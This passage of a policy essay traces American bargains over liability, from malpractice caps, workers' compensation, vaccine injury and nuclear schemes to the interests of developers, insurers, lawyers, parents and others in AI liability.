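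Caps also do little for a doctor who mainly objects to being sued at all. The American Medical Association (2020) reports that 78% of claims in one analysis ended without payment, and it presents such figures as evidence that most claims lack merit. Some surely do, but patients also drop good claims when the likely award won't cover the cost of pursuing them.

### California's cap loses four-fifths of its value

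In 1975 California capped pain-and-suffering damages in malpractice cases at $250,000, with no limit on damages for medical bills or lost income. The law, known as MICRA, did not adjust the cap for inflation. By 2022 consumer prices were about 5.4 times their 1975 level, so the cap was worth about $46,000 in 1975 dollars.

Inflation had helped lawyers by eroding the dollar thresholds in no-fault laws, but under a fixed malpractice cap it helped doctors and insurers. The real value of malpractice claims fell each year that the legislature left the cap unchanged. To reverse this, California's lawyers had to get a new law passed by the legislature or the voters.

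They tried a ballot measure in 2014, and about two thirds of voters rejected it. Next, the *Fairness for Injured Patients Act* (2019) qualified for the November 2022 ballot. It would have raised the cap to about $1.2 million, roughly the inflation-adjusted figure when its supporters drafted it, and let judges and juries exceed the cap for catastrophic injuries. Families of injured patients sponsored the measure, with support from trial lawyers and Consumer Watchdog.

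Doctors, dentists and insurers prepared an expensive campaign against the measure. Planned Parenthood's California affiliates unexpectedly sided with them, saying it would make their malpractice insurance cost more, according to Advocate's *Toward a more just MICRA*. The lawyers had already lost one such vote, but the doctors could not be sure of winning again.

In March 2022 Craig Peters and Nick Rowley, representing the lawyers' side, reached an agreement in principle with the California Medical Association and an insurance trade group. Peters (2022), in *MICRA revised*, credits the pending ballot measure with making the compromise possible. In a letter that Consumer Watchdog published, the medical association's president told doctors that the deal would "preclude another costly fight". The legislature passed the deal, and the sponsors of the ballot measure withdrew it.

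California's cap rose to $350,000 in 2023 and will reach $750,000 after ten years, then grow by 2% a year, according to Consultant360's *California Legislators Make Deal to Avoid Medical Malpractice Ballot Measure*. For deaths, the cap started at $500,000 and will reach $1 million. In 2026, the cap is $650,000 for deaths and $470,000 for other cases.

Doctors kept much of the benefit they had gained as inflation reduced the cap's real value. Even if prices rise only 2% a year after 2022, a cap would have to be about $1.69 million in 2033 to match the 1975 cap. The new cap of $750,000 would be 44% of that. The lawyers got a guaranteed increase and an end to most of the erosion from inflation, and the doctors avoided a measure that might have made the cap meaningless in the most expensive cases.

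Colorado did much the same in 2024, when its legislature agreed to raise the malpractice cap from $300,000 to $875,000 by 2029 and both sides dropped their competing ballot measures. In each state, the threat of a public vote led the legislature to pass a bill it otherwise had little reason to pass.

### Judges undo the legislature's work

Grace and Leverty found that courts or legislatures later undid 40 (27%) of the 148 tort reforms that states enacted between 1985 and 2005.

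In 2005, Illinois passed a cap on malpractice damages of $500,000 for doctors and $1 million for hospitals. The state's Supreme Court struck it down in 2010, holding that the legislature had taken over the judges' job of deciding when an award was too high. It was the third time the court had rejected a cap on damages.

Georgia's Supreme Court reached the same result a few weeks later on different grounds. A jury had awarded Betty Nestlehutt $900,000 for pain and suffering after a facelift left her disfigured, and the state's 2005 cap would have reduced this to $350,000. The court unanimously held that the cap violated her right to have a jury decide the amount.

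Florida's legislature justified its 2003 cap by pointing to soaring insurance premiums. The state's supreme court rejected the cap for deaths in 2014 and for other injuries in 2017, partly because it found no continuing insurance crisis that could justify it. Any law that legislators pass in an emergency faces the same serious risk, because a court may review it years after the emergency ends.

The risk that a court will strike down a cap can weaken it even while it remains in force. Grace and Leverty explain that an insurer that expects this may not lower its premiums, because it could end up paying the full award for injuries that happened while the cap applied. In California, many judges and lawyers were reluctant to apply the 1975 law until the state's Supreme Court upheld it ten years later. Texas avoided the problem in 2003, when voters narrowly approved an amendment that put the legislature's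 power to set caps into the state constitution.

These disputes continued in 2025. The North Carolina Medical Society (2025) and other medical groups filed a brief defending that state's cap against a constitutional challenge. Georgia, unable to cap awards, restricted by law how lawyers may suggest to a jury a figure for pain and suffering. Florida's Governor DeSantis vetoed a bill that would have let more relatives recover damages for pain and suffering when malpractice kills a patient, objecting that it contained no cap.

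### Two funds for injured babies

Virginia's no-fault fund also began with a court ruling. In the mid-1980s a federal judge ruled that the state's cap on malpractice damages was unconstitutional, which left an obstetrician facing an $8.3 million verdict. A higher court later reversed the decision, but by then insurers had restricted coverage for obstetricians, and some doctors were reportedly giving up deliveries. The state's medical societies had been working on a no-fault plan for several years, and the legislature passed one in 1987. Florida passed a similar law a year later.

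Both funds cover babies who suffer severe brain or spinal injuries during birth. This narrow definition avoided the large number of claims that made no-fault unattractive to other doctors. Virginia's definition was especially strict, since a child had to need help with every activity of daily life. The fund pays for care as the child needs it, and if the doctor has joined the scheme, the parents generally can't sue. Virginia originally paid nothing for pain and suffering, while Florida gave parents up to $100,000.

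Obstetricians got most of the benefit without paying most of the cost. By 1993, Florida's fund was collecting $16.3 million a year, of which obstetricians paid $3.6 million, hospitals about $5 million, and doctors outside the scheme $7.7 million. The state had also contributed $40 million at the start. About 90% of Florida's obstetricians joined. In Virginia, 75% of obstetricians joined, but only 38% of hospitals did.

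Few families applied at first. The Virginia medical society had predicted 40 claims a year, but Virginia's fund had received only four in total by the end of 1992. Florida's fund had received 69 by August 1993. The low numbers made the schemes look cheap, and Virginia's fund had built up about $53 million.

That surplus was misleading because each child the fund accepted could need care for decades. By 2002 Virginia's legislative auditors had concluded that the fund did not have enough to cover its long-term obligations. Florida's fund, by contrast, accumulated more than $1 billion while families complained that it refused to pay for care their children needed. In 2021, after newspapers reported those complaints, the legislature raised the payment to parents to $250,000.

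## Why did workers' compensation, vaccine and nuclear schemes pass?

The birth-injury funds cover one rare kind of harm, but American lawmakers have also made much larger bargains over lawsuits, three of which have lasted for decades. Between 1910 and 1920, 43 of the 48 state legislatures voted to adopt workers' compensation in place of most suits by injured workers against their employers. Congress capped liability for nuclear accidents in 1957, and in 1986 it created a separate system for people hurt by childhood vaccines.

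### What a miner's family could recover

In 1916 a Virginia coal miner named Jim Hurd died after slate fell on him from a mine roof. To win in court, his family would have had to prove that the company was negligent and then get past three defences, any one of which could defeat the whole claim. The company could argue that Hurd had accepted the danger when he took the job, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that Hurd's own carelessness had contributed to it.

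*Framing the Issues* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) reports that Hurd's brother asked for $8,000 and the family settled for $2,500. If Hurd had died in 1919, after Virginia adopted workers' compensation, the family would have had to show only that the accident happened at work. It would have received $100 for the funeral and half his wages, up to $10 a week, for 300 weeks, a total of at most $3,100.

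That is a little more than the settlement, but the family could no longer have held out for $8,000. Families with weak claims gained much more, because under the old rules about half the families of workers killed on the job got nothing.

### Why employers supported a law that cost them more

Fishback and Kantor estimate that employers paid accident victims one and a half to three times as much under workers' compensation as before. But employers recovered much of the increase through wages. *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) reports that lower real wages fully offset the extra benefits for nonunion coal miners and largely offset them for nonunion lumber workers. Union members gave up much less in wages, so their unions had good reason to lobby for the law.

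Nonunion workers could still come out ahead, because they had trouble buying accident insurance on their own. Suppose a lumber worker loses $10 a year in wages and gains benefits worth $10 a year on average. His average income stays the same, but his family has much better financial protection if he breaks his back.

Workers' compensation gave employers predictable costs and less conflict with their workers. It also gave insurers a bigger market, because every covered employer now had to provide for its whole workforce. Insurers' premiums from workers' compensation rose from nothing in 1911 to $114 million in 1920, while their premiums from employers' liability insurance fell by only about $41.5 million.

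Accident lawyers had the most to lose from workers' compensation, but they were a small part of the legal profession, and several state bar associations supported it. Some accident lawyers may have gained business, because many more injured workers now had claims and could still dispute how badly they were hurt or whether the injury happened at work.

Employers and workers could not make this bargain privately. Judges generally refused to enforce a contract, signed before any accident, in which a worker gave up the right to sue, and 28 states had statutes to the same effect. The worry was that workers would sell the right too cheaply. Employers who wanted certainty therefore needed a new law, so unions could bargain in the legislature over the price of that right.

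### A decade of growing liability

For years unions had tried to make suing easier instead. The number of states with laws limiting the three defences for non-railway employers rose from seven in 1900 to 23 by 1911. State supreme courts decided 154 non-railway workplace accident cases in 1900 and 490 in 1911. In Washington State, where judges had all but abolished one of the defences, liability insurance for a new, well-guarded plant cost $1.50 per $100 of payroll in 1910; the rate had once been 45 cents.

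Unions were also disappointed with the results, because many injured workers still got nothing and much of what employers paid went to insurers and lawyers. The American Federation of Labor endorsed workers' compensation in 1909, and the National Association of Manufacturers did so in 1911.

Fishback and Kantor tested what made states adopt workers' compensation sooner, using a hazard model like the one researchers later applied to liability reform. A law that limited employers' defences raised a state's chance of adopting workers' compensation in a given year by 7.9 percentage points. More dangerous industries made little difference, so legislatures seem to have responded more to employers' legal exposure than to injuries.

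Union strength had the largest relative effect of any factor in the study. The measure of union strength is imperfect because it assumes that each industry was as unionised in every state as it was nationally. Still, this evidence is better than any available for no-fault car insurance, and it suggests that rising costs and organised groups both mattered.

### Agreement in principle, war over the details

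In Ohio, unions wanted injured workers to be able to choose between benefits and a lawsuit. Suppose 100 workers have accidents, the scheme pays $500 each, and ten of them could win $4,000 in court. If nobody can sue, employers pay $50,000. If the ten can choose, they will sue, and employers will pay $85,000 and be unable to predict the next year's cost.

*The Political Process of Adopting Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) describes how Ohio's governor broke the deadlock by threatening to veto the unions' bill. Under the compromise, workers whose employers joined the scheme could sue only if the employer had broken a safety law or acted wilfully. Employers paid 90% of the premiums and workers paid 10%.

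The courts were another obstacle. In March 1911 New York's highest court struck down a compulsory compensation law, holding that it took employers' property without due process. Most other states avoided this problem by making the scheme optional but stripping the three defences from employers that stayed out. In New Jersey 90% to 95% of employers joined.

The worst fight was over who would sell the insurance. Unions wanted a state monopoly because they thought private insurers profited by denying benefits to injured workers. Insurers would have lost the business that made workers' compensation attractive to them, and farmers feared that taxpayers would have to rescue a failed fund. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Fractious Disputes over State Insurance*, count seven states that created a monopoly fund and ten that created a state fund to compete with private insurers. States adopted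 monopolies where unions were strong and insurers and farmers were weak, or where a wider reform movement took up the unions' demand.

Missouri's accident lawyers used this dispute to delay the law. After the legislature passed workers' compensation in 1919, the lawyers and the building trades unions, which wanted a state fund and higher benefits, forced a referendum, and voters narrowly rejected the law. In 1921 opponents in the legislature helped add a state fund to the next bill, apparently because they expected voters to dislike it, and that bill lost too. California's insurers had also put unpopular clauses in a no-fault measure, but the measure was their own and they weren't trying to defeat it.

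The lawyers were much less successful with their own proposal. Only 20% of voters supported their 1922 measure to make it easier to sue employers. In 1926 Missourians voted by more than two to one for a workers' compensation law with generous benefits and no state fund.

Minnesota's unions had faced the same choice between a weak law and none, and accepting a weak law made sense for a group that could keep lobbying to improve it. In 1913 their state federation accepted some of the lowest benefits in the country, over the objections of the Minneapolis unions, and then kept lobbying. By 1921 Minnesota's benefits were among the most generous.

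### Vaccine makers, doctors and parents

In the early 1980s, most states required children to have the DPT vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. A few children had seizures or died after the injection, and their parents blamed the whooping cough component. Medical researchers now doubt nearly all claims that it caused serious lasting harm.

Most of these families got nothing from the courts, but the few large verdicts alarmed manufacturers. In 1984 one jury awarded $1.1 million on the theory that the company could have developed a safer DPT vaccine. Another awarded $10 million over a polio vaccine, although that verdict did not stand. The price of a DPT dose rose from 11 cents in 1980 to $11.40 in 1986, and manufacturers attributed $8 of the increase to liability.

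Congress got involved because of fears that vaccines would run out. One of the three DPT suppliers, Wyeth, stopped distributing the vaccine, another had trouble finding insurance, and the Centers for Disease Control told doctors to delay booster shots. Burke doubts that there was a real shortage. Henry Waxman, the California Democrat who led the House health subcommittee, learned that Wyeth was still making the vaccine and sending it to a competitor to sell. But it was hard for legislators to wait and see whether the companies were bluffing.

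The parents had organised in 1982, after a television report about the vaccine brought several of them together. They and the American Academy of Pediatrics wanted compensation without proof of fault, but they disagreed about who should decide the claims. The paediatricians preferred experts in the federal health department. The parents refused, because the department promoted vaccination and so had a reason to play down injuries. They also wanted to keep the right to sue, partly to press companies to make safer vaccines.

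Representative Henry Waxman wanted a vaccine compensation bill that would be, in an aide's words, "everybody's second choice". In 1986 he won the support of Merck, the largest manufacturer, by requiring families to apply to the compensation programme before they could sue and by limiting the lawsuits they could bring afterwards. Parents withdrew their support over these changes, so he removed some of the limits. The trial lawyers' association stayed neutral.

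The Reagan administration was harder to persuade. It feared an uncontrollable new entitlement, and there was a worrying precedent. After the government accepted liability for the swine flu vaccine in the 1970s, more than 4,000 people filed claims and the government paid out over $72 million. Congressional leaders put the vaccine plan into a larger bill with a provision the administration badly wanted, which let drug companies export medicines not yet approved in the United States. Reagan signed the bill "with mixed feelings".

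The bill contained no money for the programme, so Congress added a tax the following year, initially $4.56 on each DPT dose and 29 cents on each polio dose. Families apply to special masters, lawyers who hear only vaccine cases in a federal claims court. If a child's injury appears on an official table, the government has to prove that something else caused it; otherwise, the family has to prove that the vaccine caused it.

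The programme pays for care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It also pays reasonable lawyers' fees, even for families who lose. A family that rejects the result can still sue, but not under strict liability. Companies that meet federal standards are also largely protected from punitive damages. In 2011 the Supreme Court further narrowed the right to sue by ruling that the 1986 law bars claims over a vaccine's design.

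Ohio's employers had feared that workers would take the benefits or sue, whichever paid more. Vaccine makers accepted a similar risk, because families could reject the programme's judgment and sue, but the risk turned out to be small. Of the first 421 families whose claims arose after the programme began, only 12 rejected the judgment, and Burke thinks even fewer sued. Lawsuits against DPT manufacturers fell steeply.

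### A cap for an industry that barely existed

No injured people bargained over the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Congress had opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954 and wanted them to build reactors. But utilities and equipment makers such as Westinghouse said they could not risk their whole business on an accident that no insurer would fully cover. Insurers pooled their resources to offer $60 million of coverage per plant, a very large sum for one risk at the time. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst conceivable accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage.

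The act filled part of the gap with public money.

| Layer in 1957 | Who paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance the operator had to buy | Private insurers | $60 million |
| Federal indemnity | Taxpayers | $500 million |
| Damage above $560 million | Nobody was liable | – |

The cap protected suppliers as well as the plant's owner. In the $7 billion accident, it would have covered 8% of the property damage, so a family that lost a $50,000 house could have expected about $4,000 unless Congress voted for more.

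Price-Anderson still required victims to sue, at first under ordinary state tort law, so it was not a no-fault scheme. In 1966 Congress made nuclear companies agree to give up several defences in lawsuits over serious accidents, including the defence that they had been careful. This brought the rule close to strict liability.

In 1975 Congress began replacing the taxpayers' layer of coverage with payments from the industry. If damages from an accident exceeded the private insurance, every reactor owner would pay up to $5 million per reactor. When the country reached 80 reactors in 1982, these payments could total $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, they covered the full $560 million cap. Congress later increased the payments, which raised the cap to about $16 billion today.

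The nuclear industry's influence helps explain why the Price-Anderson Act passed, but not why it survived. Burke notes that environmentalists eventually broke the industry's hold over nuclear policy. Yet Congress kept renewing the act, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years. By then companies had built and financed plants on the assumption that the liability cap would continue, and opponents could win more generous coverage without abolishing the cap.

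The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, partly because Congress had promised to act if an accident cost more. Congress has not had to keep that promise, because the worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, well within the private layer.

### How claims return to court

Engstrom described how no-fault car insurance drifted back towards litigation. Workers' compensation, the vaccine programme and the birth-injury funds drifted the same way, and she concluded that all four experiments had failed in significant respects.

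Employers can still be drawn into the kind of lawsuit that workers' compensation was supposed to spare them, mainly when an injured worker sues someone else. Suppose a factory press crushes a worker's hand. She collects $60,000 in benefits, then sues the company that made the press and wins $400,000. *Accommodating Tort Law* (Rabin, 2024) explains that the employer may try to recover the benefits from her award, while the manufacturer may try to make the employer pay part of the damages.

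The vaccine programme's problem has been more about delay. Burke cites a 1999 report by congressional auditors, which found that only 14% of claims were decided within a year and 18% took more than five years. The programme no longer had to decide who was at fault, but it still had to decide whether the vaccine had caused the injury, which was often harder. In *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts*, Engstrom examined nearly three decades of material and found that the special procedures had largely failed to make decisions faster or more consistent.

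The two sides also fought over the injury table, which was meant to simplify matters. In the 1990s the health department removed from the table a seizure disorder that had accounted for 40% of successful claims. The department said it was following the science, and medical reviews supported it. The parents saw the removal as what they had predicted would happen if health officials got control. That control can also pass to people with the opposite view. In July 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, promised to overhaul the programme.

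Slow decisions could also create a constitutional problem. In 1917 the Supreme Court upheld New York's revised workers' compensation law partly because workers who lost the right to sue got a certain and speedy remedy in return. Engstrom argues that courts may expect the same of newer schemes, and a scheme that takes five years to pay would be harder to defend.

But a scheme can disappoint its designers and still be politically secure. Burke found critics who wanted to change the vaccine programme but hardly anyone who wanted to send the cases back to ordinary courts. Engstrom's review did not cover Price-Anderson, and her criticism would not apply well to that scheme because its claims stayed in the courts.

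### Which conditions the bargains shared

In all three cases, the companies that would have to pay wanted a deal because they faced liability they could not predict or fully insure. They could also pass on much of the cost to workers through lower wages, to families and health insurers through vaccine prices, and to taxpayers and electricity customers through the Price-Anderson nuclear scheme. Coverage was also usually easier to determine than in malpractice, because it depended on whether a person worked for the employer, received a listed vaccine or was harmed by a licensed plant.

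Lawyers were not united against any of the three schemes. Vaccine cases were a tiny part of their business, and in 1957 there were no nuclear accident victims to represent. But car crashes supplied most of injury lawyers' income, and Patrick Johnston's no-fault bill failed in California despite its broad coalition. A broad coalition may therefore not be enough when lawyers have so much income at stake, though three successes and one failure are too few to establish a rule.

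A scheme could pass without an industry threatening to withdraw. Vaccine makers and nuclear suppliers could say that the country would go without their products, but most employers could not credibly threaten to stop hiring. A decade of setbacks in courts and legislatures pushed employers to accept workers' compensation. The three schemes also treated the right to sue differently. Most injured workers lost the right to sue their employers, vaccine claimants kept a limited right to sue, and nuclear victims could still sue for damages up to the cap.

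The biggest difference between the schemes was who represented the injured. Unions won higher benefits and could return to the legislature for more. Parents who campaigned over vaccine injuries won a court-like tribunal that claimants could choose to leave. The people who would live near nuclear plants had no comparable organisation in 1957, and the original act capped what they could recover without making claims easier to prove.

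## Which groups have a stake in AI liability, and what does each want?

Some people harmed by AI are better represented than the neighbours of nuclear plants were in 1957. Parents who blame chatbots for harming their children have organised and testified to Congress, but the plumbing-supply firm that lost $60,000 to a forged invoice has no comparable group to represent it. The companies that might have to pay are better organised, but they disagree about which of them should pay.

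### Large developers

A large developer would pay least under a rule that protected it in every state, such as a federal safe harbour. It would pay most under strict liability, because careful testing would be no defence. It could accept negligence, since outsiders struggle to prove what a careful developer would have done differently, and a rich company can afford to fight each case. A cap on damages would limit the rare huge award. A no-fault fund would suit the developer only if the levy cost less than the lawsuits the fund replaced.

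OpenAI has publicly backed an Illinois safe harbour bill, SB 3444, which would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would cover only companies that had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore be liable for 99 deaths but not for 100. The bill would not help OpenAI with the lawsuits it already faces over individual deaths. In a statement quoted by PPC Land, the company said it supports such approaches because they focus on reducing serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology.

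Anthropic opposed the bill, and its spokesman called the protection a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Fortune, 2026). A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may expect to gain from rules that punish carelessness. But Anthropic's standard contracts, like OpenAI's, limit what business customers can recover from the company, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

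OpenAI may also accept some liability in return for a single national rule. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the most supportive AI company in bipartisan talks at the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), published the same day, described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies, which is the starting point of a negligence claim. If both reports were about the same talks, OpenAI was prepared to accept a federal duty of care in exchange for relief from state AI laws. The cost to the company would depend on whether victims could enforce the duty or only a federal agency could.

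### Start-ups, open models and their investors

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer usually can't see what people do with it or withdraw it if something goes wrong, and earns nothing from most copies.

Suppose 50,000 businesses use a model, and it causes an average of $200 of harm a year at each. Under strict liability, the developer would owe $10 million a year. A developer that sold access to the model could add $200 to each customer's annual bill, but one that gave the model away would have nobody to charge. In *Strict liability is gaining traction*, Kahn (2026) counts damage to open-source development among the drawbacks of strict liability.

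The threat is smaller for a company with few assets. A start-up with $20 million in assets that causes $500 million of harm will pay at most 4% of it, and its investors will normally lose only what they put in. Kahn also noted that Character.AI, the company Megan Garcia sued, had filed for bankruptcy by mid-October. If small developers can't pay, victims' lawyers will look for a richer company to sue, as Garcia's did by also suing Google.

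The best-funded investors want less regulation. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run one of the largest venture capital firms, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates.) The network wants light rules and one national law that overrides state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. A single national law would suit start-ups, which would struggle to comply with 50 sets of rules. Start-ups would have less reason to support a safe harbour that required an expensive audit.

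Some small developers want protection from lawsuits, but Bria AI endorsed the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. A Bria executive said in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* that the bill's greatest value would be clear standards for responsible development. Such standards help a company that already meets them, particularly if its customers are nervous about AI.

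### Businesses that use AI

Deployers already bear most of the risk under their contracts with developers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. CSIS found comparable terms at other developers, and reports that even large companies accept them because they have few suppliers to choose from. The main exception is intellectual property, where several developers cover customers who are sued.

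Suppose the bookkeeping company pays $400 a month for its model. If a court orders it to pay the supply firm $60,000, it can recover at most $4,800 from the developer and must pay the other $55,200 itself.

The supply firm never signed that contract, so the contract doesn't stop it from suing the developer. Deployers would therefore gain from a law that made such suits easier. Under the AI LEAD Act, deployers would be liable only if they substantially modified an AI system or intentionally misused it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. A bookkeeping company that used the agent as sold would probably face little risk of liability under the act.

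Developers can reply that the deployer chose the task and decided whether a person had to approve payments. Both sides have a point, since the bookkeeping company could have required approval for new accounts, but only the developer could have made the model better at spotting forged invoices. Deployers might also be worse off if developers bore all the liability. Kahn warns that strict liability could push AI companies into their customers' markets, since a developer that has to pay for bookkeeping errors may prefer to sell bookkeeping itself.

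The US Chamber of Commerce has members on both sides of the question of who should pay, which makes it awkward to campaign on. Its members can more easily agree on reducing total liability. A damages cap helps whichever member loses the case, and federal preemption spares them all from separate state laws. The Chamber has the resources for such a campaign. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 91 Chamber lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2025, more than for any other organisation. Microsoft had 63 and Meta 55. Companies better known as users of AI also had many lobbyists, including Walmart with 28.

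### Why insurers need some liability

Most business insurance policies predate generative AI and don't mention it, so they generally cover losses it causes. But more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April, according to CSIS. The standard policy wording that many American insurers use has included an optional exclusion for generative AI since January 2026.

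Some exclusions are very broad. W.R. Berkley proposed one for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If the bookkeeping company's policy had this wording, its insurer could refuse to pay the supply firm's claim even if the real mistake was a manager's decision to switch off the approval step.

CSIS calls this a retreat, but an approved exclusion has no effect until an insurer puts it in a policy. AIG, for example, obtained the right to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to do so. An analysis by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, better indicates what businesses can buy. Adapted from work by the broker Aon, it compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, cover was available for 13, limited for nine and excluded for 90.

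A business doesn't need every type of policy to cover every risk, so 90 exclusions don't mean that 80% of AI losses are uninsurable. Ordinary liability policies still cover injuries and property damage from defective AI, but covering stolen money usually requires a separate crime policy, which most businesses don't have. The supply firm is therefore at a disadvantage, because tort law and insurance both protect against physical harm better than financial loss.

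Insurers are wary of covering AI errors partly because one fault can hurt thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 to an AI error in a given year. It should expect about 100 claims, or $10 million. If the errors are unrelated, there will almost always be between 70 and 130 claims, so a premium of $1,300 per business would nearly always be enough. That premium would fall far short if a single fault caused losses at thousands of the businesses in the same year.

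Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and a single flaw hits either all of them or none. The average cost is still $10 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $1 billion, which is 77 years of premiums. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't afford one AI provider's mistake becoming 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

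Insurers also know little about what they would be insuring. CSIS cites a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's insurance market, which found that insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI. If an insurer can't tell a careless business from a careful one, it charges both the same premium, so careless businesses have more reason to buy coverage.

A few insurers are trying to solve this problem. Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance, and underwriters at Beazley ask about a customer's controls on AI before offering cover. In June 2026 CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy. But these specialist products have limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. The largest developers can buy more, but still not enough to cover their largest potential losses. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, less than a third of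 the smallest property loss that would count as a catastrophe under SB 3444. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

Despite these difficulties, insurers have little reason to welcome a law that made AI companies immune, because a business that nobody can sue doesn't need liability insurance. Malpractice insurers wanted steadier claims, not necessarily smaller ones, and workers' compensation gave insurers a much bigger market. The same reasoning suggests that insurers would want moderate AI liability, with a cap or fixed benefits and ideally a requirement to buy cover. Companies appear to want such cover. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Some may not buy it in practice, but the proportions are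 high.

AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Insurers would probably like the extra customers, unless the law also set their prices or forced them to cover everyone who applied. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop, similar to the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power, in which the government would cover the largest losses. That would make a year with $1 billion in losses insurable, with taxpayers bearing part of the cost.

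Insurers' interests also differ. A specialist that sells AI cover gains customers when a general insurer excludes AI from its policies. A health insurer that pays an injured person's medical bills may want to recover those costs from the developer, so strong liability could save it money. Many insurers are also deployers because they use AI in their own operations.

### Doctors and hospitals

A doctor can face an ordinary malpractice claim for relying on an AI tool that misses a tumour, or for ignoring a tumour the tool finds. Doctors would therefore gain from a rule that moved responsibility to the tool's developer. The AI LEAD Act would cover AI used in health care and allow product liability claims against developers, according to *Durbin, Hawley Join to Introduce Products Liability Cause of Action Bill*, a note by the health-care law firm Hooper Lundy.

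Damages caps could give patients' lawyers a reason to prefer a product claim against an AI developer to a malpractice claim against a doctor. Suppose a jury in California values a patient's pain and suffering at $1 million. If the doctor is to blame, the malpractice cap reduces that sum to $470,000 in 2026. The cap protects health-care providers, so it would not reduce an award against a software company that was entirely to blame. Doctors could also prefer the product claim, although they and patients' lawyers have fought over malpractice for 50 years.

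Hospitals are in a weaker position than doctors because they choose the tools and may adapt them. A hospital that retrained a diagnostic model on its own patients' records might be liable under the AI LEAD Act for having "substantially modified" it. Medical device makers, by contrast, could be treated as developers. The American Hospital Association had 28 lobbyists working on AI issues in 2025, and the device maker Medtronic had 30.

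### Plaintiffs' lawyers and parents

Plaintiffs' lawyers gain from rules that make cases easier to prove, such as strict liability and product liability, and from rules that make awards larger. A cap, a safe harbour or federal preemption would reduce their fees. A no-fault scheme that barred lawsuits could end their AI liability work, while an add-on scheme, which still allows lawsuits, would leave it mostly intact.

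In a statement to a Senate forum on AI, apparently from late 2023, their national association, the American Association for Justice, asked Congress to let people sue both developers and deployers, preserve state law and deny AI companies protection under Section 230. It also asked for a ban on forced arbitration, in which a customer agrees in advance to take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The association argued that a business should still be responsible for a decision it hands to AI, and that a company that trains the system badly should be responsible too. Being able to sue both helps victims, since one defendant may be insolvent or hard to prove a case against, and it gives lawyers two defendants to negotiate with.

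The association supports product liability only as an addition to other claims. In the same statement, it complained that technology companies wanted to treat every driverless-car crash as a product case, which would make it much harder for victims to win. This position is consistent with its endorsement of the AI LEAD Act as long as ordinary negligence claims survive alongside the new federal claim.

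In September 2026 the association's chief executive, Lipsen (2026), described a year spent mostly on defence. She wrote in *From driverless cars to pesticide immunity* that the association had opposed the Federal Trade Commission's call for national AI "guardrails" because it thought they would weaken state remedies. It had also filed 34 briefs in other people's court cases in less than a year, on AI and many other subjects. Lipsen credited parents with leading the fight to hold technology companies legally responsible for harm to children.

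The parents' groups include ParentsSOS and Parents RISE!, and they work with child-safety organisations such as Fairplay. They have much less money than the companies, but they have persuaded both Dick Durbin, a liberal Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, who sponsor the AI LEAD Act. Three parents testified at the hearing where Durbin previewed the bill. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, a comparison that is much easier to explain to the public than the economic loss rule.

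Lawyers stayed neutral when the parents of children injured by vaccines negotiated their compensation programme. On AI liability, lawyers and parents are working together, and both want access to a jury. Their interests could still diverge. A family that wants a company to change its product may refuse a settlement its lawyer would like to accept, and another family may prefer quick compensation from a fund that would pay the lawyer very little. The supply firm matters less to parents because it lost money rather than a child, and less to lawyers because its case would earn them relatively little.

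### Safety organisations, unions and attorneys general

AI safety organisations mainly want liability to make developers more careful before anything goes wrong. Encode AI endorsed the AI LEAD Act, arguing that it would hold AI to the same standards as cars, toys and medicines. Such groups have particular reason to oppose SB 3444, which would remove the threat of a lawsuit for the disasters they worry about most. But liability is a limited deterrent to such disasters, because a developer can't lose more than it owns. The prospect of causing $500 billion of harm may frighten its owners no more than the prospect of causing $50 billion. Safety groups therefore have a reason to want compulsory insurance or direct regulation as well.

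Unions have less at stake in liability than in AI's effect on jobs, because a worker replaced by AI normally has no tort claim. Liability matters more when AI injures someone at work, because workers' compensation still lets an injured employee sue the maker of the machine. Unions would probably want to keep that claim. They would also want job applicants to be able to sue over biased hiring software, as some are doing in a case against Workday.

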